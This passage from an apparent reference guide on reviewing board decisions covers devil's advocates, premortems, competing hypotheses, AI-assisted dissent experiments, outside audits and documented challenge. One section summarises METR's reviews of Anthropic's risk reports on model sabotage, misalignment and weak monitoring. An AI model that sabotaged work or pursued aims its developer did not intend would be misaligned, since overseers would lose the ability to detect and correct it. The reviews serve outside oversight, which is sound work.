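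Before assigning a critic, a chair can look for real dissent by asking each director and senior manager privately how they would vote and why. If the head of purchasing already thinks a proposed acquisition is a mistake, they should present the case against it. If nobody objects, the chair has to either assign a critic or go without one.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a technique devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, every participant criticizes the plan. The leader asks the group to imagine that it is three years later and the plan, such as an acquisition, has failed. Participants spend a few minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure, then take turns reading them aloud. The Uncertainty Project, a guide to decision methods, recommends that nobody object to or discuss any reason at this stage. The group then combines similar reasons, may estimate how likely each is, and decides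 which ones call for a change of plan or a further check.

The method makes it safer to speak because a person who names a weakness is following instructions, not attacking a colleague's plan. McDermott (2023) describes a class on the technique at a 2022 conference, which Klein opened by giving the audience time to read the agenda and asking for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, and McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away.

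The main controlled evidence concerns confidence in a plan. *The premortem*, by Collins, summarises a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a flu outbreak in one of five ways. Students who imagined that the plan had failed (the premortem group) lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

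Lower confidence helps only if people were overconfident. A technique that lowered confidence in both good and bad plans would make a board more cautious without helping it choose between them, and an experiment with a single plan cannot rule this out. The later recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret, because a solution can reassure people without working.

Collins also quotes a popular claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at identifying reasons for future outcomes. Even if the figure is right, it only measures how well people explain outcomes, and a board could list 30 percent more reasons for failure and still make the same decision. A premortem is therefore most useful early in a red-team review, as a source of questions. If six people write "the big customer left", the team can spend the next day finding out why that customer might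 leave.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Sometimes a red team needs to decide which of several explanations is right, for example when it asks why the supplier's owner is selling. Intelligence agencies use a method for such questions called the analysis of competing hypotheses, from Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list every plausible explanation and every relevant piece of evidence, and rate in a matrix how well each piece fits each explanation. They give little weight to evidence that fits all the explanations equally well. Then they choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. They also test whether the conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence, and note what future events would count against it.

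Here is a small invented matrix for the supplier:

| Evidence | Owner wants to retire | Company needs money for a new factory | Owner expects to lose the largest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales have grown for three years | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The company has plenty of cash | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| The owner is only 50 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |

The sales growth fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help choose between them. The method favours the third because no evidence counts against it. But the method ignores how common each reason is. Suppose that 60 percent of such owners sell to retire, 30 percent to raise money and 10 percent because they expect to lose a customer. Suppose also that a poor fit makes a piece of evidence a third as likely as it would otherwise be.

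Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies each starting figure by how likely the evidence is under that explanation. This gives 60 × ⅓ = 20 for retirement, 30 × ⅓ = 10 for the factory and 10 × 1 = 10 for the customer. Dividing each result by the total of 40 gives probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent. The evidence has raised the probability of the worrying explanation, the customer, from 10 to 25 percent, so the team should investigate it, but retirement is still twice as likely.

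*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of them randomly assigned to a half-day of training in it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. Of the 25 trained analysts, 9 (36 percent) chose the most probable tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33 percent). A random guess would have been right 25 percent of the time.

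Training improved some habits. Fifteen trained analysts tested how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, but only one untrained analyst did. However, only 3 trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 untrained analysts. Nine trained analysts also reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, while the conclusions of all 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed the comparison matched theirs.

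Only five of the trained analysts followed the method's central rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. The experiment therefore tested the method as people use it, which is what matters to a company thinking of buying the training. With 50 analysts, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. A red team can still use the matrix to make sure it has considered several explanations, but it should not choose between them by counting the evidence against each.

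### AI as the devil's advocate

An AI system is an attractive candidate for the role of assigned dissenter because, unlike an employee, it can disagree with the chief executive without risking a career. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, made an early attempt at this with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They asked 350 people in 120 groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each group also saw the prediction of a separate statistical model that the researchers had deliberately trained on unrepresentative data.

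The researchers tested four versions of the advocate. It challenged either the statistical model's prediction or the group's majority view, and it either asked a few questions at the start or joined in throughout. Only the version that kept challenging the prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.269), or at most about seven percentage points. Because the researchers tested four versions, one result whose interval barely excludes zero could easily be due to chance.

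No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong predictions, which is the effect a company would most want. People who worked with the most successful version rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did. A company that chose its methods by participant satisfaction would therefore have dropped the most successful one.

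Rank can also weaken the effect of objections from an AI devil's advocate. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 96 people were randomly assigned to be seniors or juniors, in 24 groups of three seniors and one junior. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group worked once without AI and once with one of two systems. The first produced its own counterarguments. The second also let the junior send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

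Juniors were more satisfied with the decision when the AI system made its own counterarguments. When the system could relay the juniors' objections, their sense that it was safe to disagree fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale. Some had expected the system to give their views more weight, but the seniors dismissed those views. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. The task had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether more dissent would have led to better choices.

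*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with an AI devil's advocate. One junior participant said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted the extra effort was worthwhile if the decision stayed the same. Directors might reasonably have the same doubt about any form of dissent.

The best recent result comes from an AI system that facilitated the discussion as well as raising objections. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision. Each member had some facts about the candidates that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that this would help. It summarised the discussion, encouraged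 quiet members to speak and argued for another candidate when the group seemed to agree too soon. It did not have access to the candidates' ratings.

Without AI, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent). With AI, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent), both when GPT-5 wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. Groups that received messages sent to the whole group also mentioned more of the privately held facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without AI.

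This resembles finding an omission much more than challenging a prediction does. In the acquisition example, one manager may know about the new lawnmower range and another may know who the supplier's customers are, while neither sees the connection. But the experiment did not test the devil's advocate messages separately from the summaries and encouragement. Groups with AI were also far more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so some of the gain may have come from greater agreement rather than better information. The participants were strangers chatting online about a question with a right answer, and the groups with AI were compared with groups that had no facilitator, not with groups that had a good chair.

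For now, a company can reasonably use an AI system to prepare the challenge and have people deliver it. A red team might ask it for twenty ways the acquisition could fail, discard the implausible ones and investigate the rest. The team should ask it to attack the paper, since challenging the directors' own opinions had little effect in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues. Using a different model from the one that drafted the paper is sensible, although different models share many errors.

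### When dissent becomes a ritual

Critics of assigned dissent say that it soon becomes a ceremony in which everyone knows who will object and that the objector does not mean it. The board listens politely, approves the deal and notes in the minutes that it considered the other side. Nemeth's results suggest that this could be harmful if it strengthens the majority's view. Assigned advocates may also argue poorly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which they struggled to argue for positions they did not hold, which made their counterarguments superficial. Premortems have the same problem. Klein co-wrote a 2019 paper, cited by Gandhi (2021), on their misuse on Wall Street.

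One answer is to improve how devil's advocates perform their role. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil’s Advocates* recommends practice and coaching, and says advocates should ask thoughtful questions and help develop several strong options. INTHEBLACK's *Getting devil's advocate roles right* relays advice to appoint at least two advocates in groups of seven or more. A second advocate makes it harder for the group to isolate the first. However, coaching does not make an advocate sincere, and both articles offer business advice rather than experimental evidence.

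Assigned critics are more useful when they look for facts. In Nemeth's experiment, the sincere dissenter and the assigned advocate used the same arguments, so only sincerity could make a difference. A red team with access to the data room, however, can find new information. If a reviewer points out that the manufacturer competes with the supplier's largest customer, directors can confirm it whether or not the reviewer opposes the deal. Facts cannot settle every strategic question, and on matters of judgement a sincere opponent will probably still be more persuasive than an assigned one.

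A company can also check whether its reviews have become a ritual by counting how many of the last ten led to a changed price, a new condition or an abandoned plan. A count of zero is a warning, but it could also mean that the papers were good. To tell the difference, the company can take an old paper, remove a fact that mattered to the decision, such as the pension debt, and give the paper to a red team that has never seen it. If the team still does not ask about pensions after a week with the original documents, the company should change the team or the way it works before relying on it for the next acquisition.

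## Review by outside bodies

A red team of employees still works for people who can promote or dismiss them. The manufacturer could instead ask an outside body to examine the acquisition paper. An accounting firm that has valued dozens of such suppliers may know how often customers leave after a change of owner, and its staff do not need the chief executive's goodwill to keep their jobs. But the firm may want the manufacturer's business again next year. The value of its review depends on who chooses and pays the firm, what it is allowed to see, whom it is allowed to tell, and whether anyone has to answer its criticisms.

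### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The best evidence on how it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. State law required certain factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a different system and left the other 240 under the old one.

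Under the new system, researchers assigned auditors to factories at random instead of letting factories choose their own, and a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7 percent of factories were over the limit, while the true share was 59 percent. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of the 93 factories in every 100 with clean reports were over the limit. That is 56 percent, close to the 59 percent for all factories, so the regulator learned very little from a clean report.

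Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems, so it did not come from replacing dishonest auditors. Factories responded to the new system by cutting their pollution 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, and a company that copies only the fixed fee has no evidence that the fee alone will work. A company can still copy most of the package. The board's audit committee, rather than the deal's sponsor, can choose the reviewer and agree a fee that does not depend on the conclusion or on whether the purchase goes ahead. It can also pay someone else to redo a small part of the review, such as by rereading ten contracts. Repeat checks work less well for judgements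 about strategy, because nobody can measure next year's sales as a technician can measure smoke from a chimney.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have also examined a company's written arguments about risk, which resemble a board paper more than pollution readings do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed parts of several of these reports in 2026.

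| Review published | What METR examined | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| March | Report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Evidence generally clearly represented, with room for more analysis |
| May | February report's section on AI automating research and development | Risk very low, but evidence inadequate |
| October | August report's section on misalignment, meaning AI systems with aims their developer did not intend | Risk low, but evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
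| November | August report's section on automated research and development | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly already crossed |

These documents do not establish that AI helped to prepare the risk analysis. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so Claude reviewed at least part of the analysis, but it may not have drafted the text or made the calculations. The case is evidence about outside review of a company's risk analysis in general, and a company should be careful about applying it to papers that AI wrote.

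The reviewer may also have used AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model use, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. If the tokens were for Claude, any mistake Claude tends to make with such data could have entered METR's review too.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

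The May review shows why a reviewer should give separate verdicts on a paper's conclusion and on its evidence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

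The report's argument also had a gap, because it concentrated on AI that automates research completely. METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before that point. A checker who only traced the survey figures to their source would have found the miscounted answer but not this omission.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A board needs to know both whether a reviewer accepts a conclusion and whether the report alone supports it. Suppose an outside reviewer agrees that a parts supplier's largest customer will stay, but only because the reviewer knows the customer's other source of parts is closing. The directors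 can act on the conclusion, but they should not trust the strategy team's reasoning in its next paper.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Readers can see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded. If a company lets a reviewer issue only a final, agreed version, readers lose this information, and the company's own directors may never learn what was wrong with the first draft.

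In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also accepted a conclusion but not the argument for it. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason for reassurance will stop applying as the models improve. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

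### A number just below the threshold

The November review found an understatement in Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up the company's own progress, for which its safety policy sets an early warning threshold. The public version of the August report acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

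In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

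The public wording was compatible with Anthropic's central estimate, so a fact-checker could have passed it. The same thing can easily happen in an acquisition paper. In the previous section's example, the purchase is worth its price only if the chance of losing the largest customer is below one in five. Suppose the strategy team privately estimates that chance at 19.7 percent, give or take several points, and writes "below one in five" in the paper. The wording matches the estimate, but the directors will think the margin is comfortable when the decision is almost evenly balanced. Only a reviewer who sees the working papers can tell them how close it is.

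METR's measurement was also uncertain. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that a ratio near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The main estimate, from a combined index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analytical choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The review is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic's wording hid a close call than that the true ratio was above two.

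### What the reviewer saw and the public did not

METR's access grew overall during the year, although its October review was lighter than the one in March. For the March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. For the October review, they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. For the November work, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

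Readers of the November results could check much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list, in general terms, what it could not discuss.

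A report can make a company look better than it is if it leaves out evidence, even if every sentence in it is true. Anthropic's public August report omitted examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that outsiders must trust an evaluator not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and a company can get away with hiring the friendly one.

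Anthropic has a substantial reason for redacting, because publishing a method for building stronger models faster could increase the danger that the review was meant to assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for evaluators as the solution, because they can study sensitive material and publish reasoned conclusions. This helps the public only to the extent that people trust the evaluators.

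This problem is easier for a board, because directors already receive confidential information and an outside reviewer can usually give them the evidence as well as the verdict. But management may pass on only a one-line summary, such as "the reviewers found no serious concerns", which would leave the directors knowing as little as the public knew about Anthropic. The full review should therefore go straight to the directors, as a red team's report should.

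The reviewer should also be free to say what it asked for and did not get. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on the subject, but it disclosed that Anthropic had dropped the check. Otherwise, readers might have assumed that nobody had thought of the question.

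### Independence without a fee

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, so the most obvious problem in Gujarat did not arise. But METR still depends on companies for the access it needs to do this kind of work, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access in future. It also disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

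Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would have to step aside under the independence rules for financial auditors, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

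The essay appeared in September, before METR published its two most critical reviews. Those reviews are good evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, but they do not resolve the worry about shared assumptions. In May, October and November, METR criticised the evidence or the wording but agreed that the risk was low. It may have agreed because the risk was low, or because people in the same circles tend to overlook the same dangers. The public cannot easily tell which while the most informative evidence is secret.

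Anthropic has since engaged evaluators from other backgrounds, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Different backgrounds should make shared blind spots less likely, although a consultancy's reputation does not guarantee careful work, as errors in such firms' own reports show. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a test is repeatable, a second team with different personal ties and opinions can run it again.

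The right to block publication affects independence too. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving its comments. Still, a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start, and nobody can see that in the finished text. Anthropic has since given up this right for METR's embedded team. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the new terms. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November publications, by contrast, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

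### What employees may tell a reviewer

Documents rarely contain everything a reviewer needs. For example, a manufacturer's sales director may know that a supplier's largest customer is testing a competitor's parts, but will tell an outside reviewer only if they feel free to talk.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain employees' freedom to talk to outside reviewers can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was how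 Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff disclose, even to a reviewer it has invited. But employees who cannot tell where the limits are will probably say less than the rules allow. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

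Before the review begins, the manufacturer can reduce this uncertainty by writing down which subjects and documents staff may discuss with the reviewer, naming someone outside the deal team who will answer questions about doubtful cases the same day, and promising not to punish anyone who follows that person's advice. The reviewer should also be able to interview people without their managers present. Anthropic says it encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. That instruction is helpful, but an employee deciding whether to mention something awkward may still want to know exactly what it covers.

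### Who has to answer

METR cannot make Anthropic act on the criticisms it publishes. Anthropic did respond to the dispute over the threshold in an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR's review. In it, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. This moved its official position closer to METR's but left open whether the July models had already crossed the threshold, which was METR's point. The filing's timing is weak evidence that the review caused the change, since Anthropic's models had been improving all along.

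Anthropic's governance offers another route. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Management can ignore the findings of a reviewer it invited, but if the trust or the board commissions the review, management has to answer to someone who can replace it.

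Legislators can also make outside review compulsory. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law to require it of AI companies. The law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier developers build the most advanced AI models, so the law does not cover the manufacturer, which only uses them.

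A legal requirement for audits does not ensure that auditors report what they find. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, yet most violations of the particulate limit went unreported. If AI developers can choose their auditors, pay them directly and replace them the following year, those auditors will have much the same incentives as Gujarat's had before the experiment.

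## Documented challenge and the decision record

In documented challenge, a named person objects to a paper in writing, its authors must answer in writing, and the decision-maker reads both before deciding. If nobody had to reply, a reviewer could report that a clause lets the supplier's largest customer leave, and the report might change nothing. The decision record contains the objections and answers, what people checked, and who decided.

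### How the challenge works

Staff who write a paper first disclose how they used AI, noting as they work what the system found, summarised, calculated, drafted or recommended. Every paper should carry this note, even if it only reads "none". If papers get extra scrutiny only when staff disclose AI use, staff will learn not to disclose it.

The chair of the board or committee then names one challenger, because when six people are asked for comments, each can easily leave the work to the others. The challenger should meet the American bank regulators' conditions for effective challenge, which are expertise, independence and enough standing to get the paper changed. For the acquisition, that could be the finance director of another division.

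The challenger numbers the objections and ties each one to a claim or an omission. For example, the challenger would write "Page 9 assumes the customer will stay, but we now compete with it in lawnmowers" rather than "The customer analysis feels optimistic", which is too vague for the authors to answer. The authors answer each objection in writing, as they would a red team's. The challenger decides whether the answer settles the matter, because authors who can close objections to their own paper will tend to close them all.

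Some objections will still be open when the meeting approaches, and without a rule for handling them the sponsor can win by delaying an answer. Under a workable rule, someone checks disputed facts, such as what a contract allows, against the source before the paper goes out. For disputed judgements, such as whether a customer will stay, the paper opens with both views, at equal length and in each side's own words. If nobody can establish a fact in time, the directors can postpone the decision or record that they are deciding without it.

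Finally, the authors, the challenger and the sponsor sign a numbered version of the paper before the vote, each for their own work. A later change requires rechecking only the parts that depend on it. For example, a new price means checking the valuation again but not the customer's contract.

### What the record holds

The record should let someone who was not involved reconstruct the work. It should include the AI model and version, the prompts, the sources, the checks and who did them, the errors found, and the changes made. It should also list the checks that nobody did.

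The team has to save the outputs it relied on as well as the prompts, because suppliers update their models and even the same version can give different answers to the same prompt. It should fill in the record as it works, because a record written after the vote tends to describe the process people meant to follow rather than the one they followed.

Here is a short, invented record for the acquisition:

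| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy the supplier for £52 million |
| Paper | Version 7, signed 9 October, for the board meeting on 14 October |
| AI use | Model name and version; summarised the data room and drafted sections 2 to 5. Staff built the valuation. Prompts and outputs saved |
| Main sources | Signed customer contract and both amendments; last year's invoices and bank statements |
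| Checks done | Finance checked all 40 material claims and a random 30 of the other 160, and rebuilt the valuation |
| Checks not done | 130 lesser claims; no contact with the customer, because the seller forbids it |
| Errors found | Paper said the customer could not leave before 2031, but it can if the supplier changes hands. Two minor figures wrong |
| Changes made | All three corrected; valuation now shows the supplier with and without the customer |
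| Objection 1 | Paper omits the pension scheme. Answer: section added, and the seller will cover the shortfall. Settled |
| Objection 2 | Customer may leave because we compete with it. Sponsor puts the chance at 10 percent, challenger at 30. Not settled |
| Forecasts to review | Supplier's sales growth next year: strategy team 8 percent, finance 3 percent |
| Outcome | Board approves, provided the customer first gives up its right to leave. One director votes against |

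The second objection shows why directors need to know the numbers behind a disagreement. The red team calculated that the supplier's expected value is £56 million at the sponsor's estimate of 10 percent, which is more than the price, but £48 million at the challenger's 30 percent, which is less. The line on checks not done is also useful, because two errors in a sample of 30 suggest eight or nine more among the 130 unchecked claims. Finance judged those claims immaterial, and the directors can decide whether to accept that judgement.

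### Matching effort to the stakes

If a company applied all this to every paper, its staff would soon fill in the forms without reading the papers. It can instead set the effort according to how much it could lose if the analysis is wrong, how hard the decision is to undo, and how much of the analysis rests on AI.

The scheme below is this reference's own proposal, not a legal or industry standard. Its thresholds are judgements that a company should adjust.

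| Level | Possible loss, as a share of annual profit | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 percent | Disclosure of AI use; the author opens the sources of material claims; half-page record |
| 2 | 1 to 10 percent | Someone else checks the material claims; named challenger; written objections and answers; full record |
| 3 | Over 10 percent | As level 2, plus a rebuilt valuation and a red team; the board considers outside review |

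The possible loss sets the starting level. A level 2 paper moves to level 3 if the company could not undo the decision within a year, or if AI did most of the analysis and nobody has separately read the sources. A level 1 paper moves to level 2 only if both conditions are true, because small mistakes are usually cheaper to correct than to prevent.

The starting level depends on the possible loss, not the full price. If the customer left, the manufacturer would have paid £52 million for a business worth £20 million, a loss of £32 million. If the manufacturer's annual profits were £80 million, that loss would be 40 percent of them, so the acquisition would start at level 3. A software contract that could lose the company £2 million starts at level 2 and moves up because it lasts three years. A right to cancel after six months would keep it at level 2, so the company can sometimes negotiate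 terms that make a decision reversible instead of paying for review.

Sponsors have an incentive to assign their own papers a low level, or to split one large decision into several small ones. The company secretary could assign the level instead, and count related decisions as one.

### Whether having to justify a decision improves it

Documented challenge is based on the assumption that people think harder when they know they will have to explain themselves. The relevant experiments are mostly old and come from aviation, and they only partly support this assumption.

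In *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, Skitka measured how people behave when they have an automated aid and no special duty to account for their work. Eighty students flew simulated flights containing 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six events and gave false instructions on six others. These students knew the aid could be wrong and their other instruments never were. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and 23.1 percent followed all six. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18.

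Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. Similarly, a company that looked only at the average quality of its papers could see an improvement while its staff stopped noticing the errors that AI introduces.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer false instructions. A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60 percent of the time than when it was right 80 percent, but this difference disappeared among those who had to account for their performance.

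The result for professionals is less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots, imposing accountability had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A formal demand may add little for people whose job already makes them answerable, or careful pilots may simply report feeling more accountable. Experienced managers resemble the pilots more than the students, so requiring another signature may not change how they read a paper.

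Accountability seems to have the clearest benefits when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, and do not know what their audience thinks. This finding comes from a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, cited in Wilkins (2019), *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. The chair should therefore tell the strategy team about the challenge when commissioning the paper, and pick a challenger whose opinion of the deal the team cannot guess. If the team has to justify itself only to a chief executive who wants the deal, it may look for arguments the chief executive will like. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites earlier work on how anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse.

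### Answering for the process or for the result

A company can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision or for how it turned out. A decision record is mainly a tool for the first kind, accountability for process. Researchers long favoured accountability for process because pressure for results can make people anxious and reluctant to abandon a failing plan.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks, where each piece of information adds to or subtracts from the answer. It had no such advantage in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on another. The acquisition involves both kinds of task. Adding up the supplier's debts is simple. Assessing the termination clause is complex, because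 the clause is harmless while the supplier keeps its owner but decisive once the manufacturer buys the supplier.

*How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) describes an experiment closer to a board's work. The experiment used eye-tracking to study how people choose projects to fund. A focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on results, but van Rinsum warns that process accountability may push people to concentrate on unimportant details.

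The largest experiment suggests the opposite. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions about world events. They randomly assigned participants to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both, and measured the accuracy of each group's averaged forecasts with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. For a question with two answers, a forecaster who gives 75 percent to the right one scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125.

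| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent constant probability on the right answer of two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

A separate group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.411, but that comparison is weaker because its members had joined by a different route and received no training. The one clear benefit of process accountability was that participants wrote explanations that helped other people forecast better. Directors need such explanations in a board paper because they have to judge other people's reasoning.

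The way Chang and colleagues scored process may explain part of the difference. Half the score came from counts of activity, such as the number of forecasts people made per question and the number of links in their explanations. People can raise these counts without thinking any better, although the researchers did not tell participants exactly what was being counted. Scoring decision records by the number of sources listed would have the same weakness.

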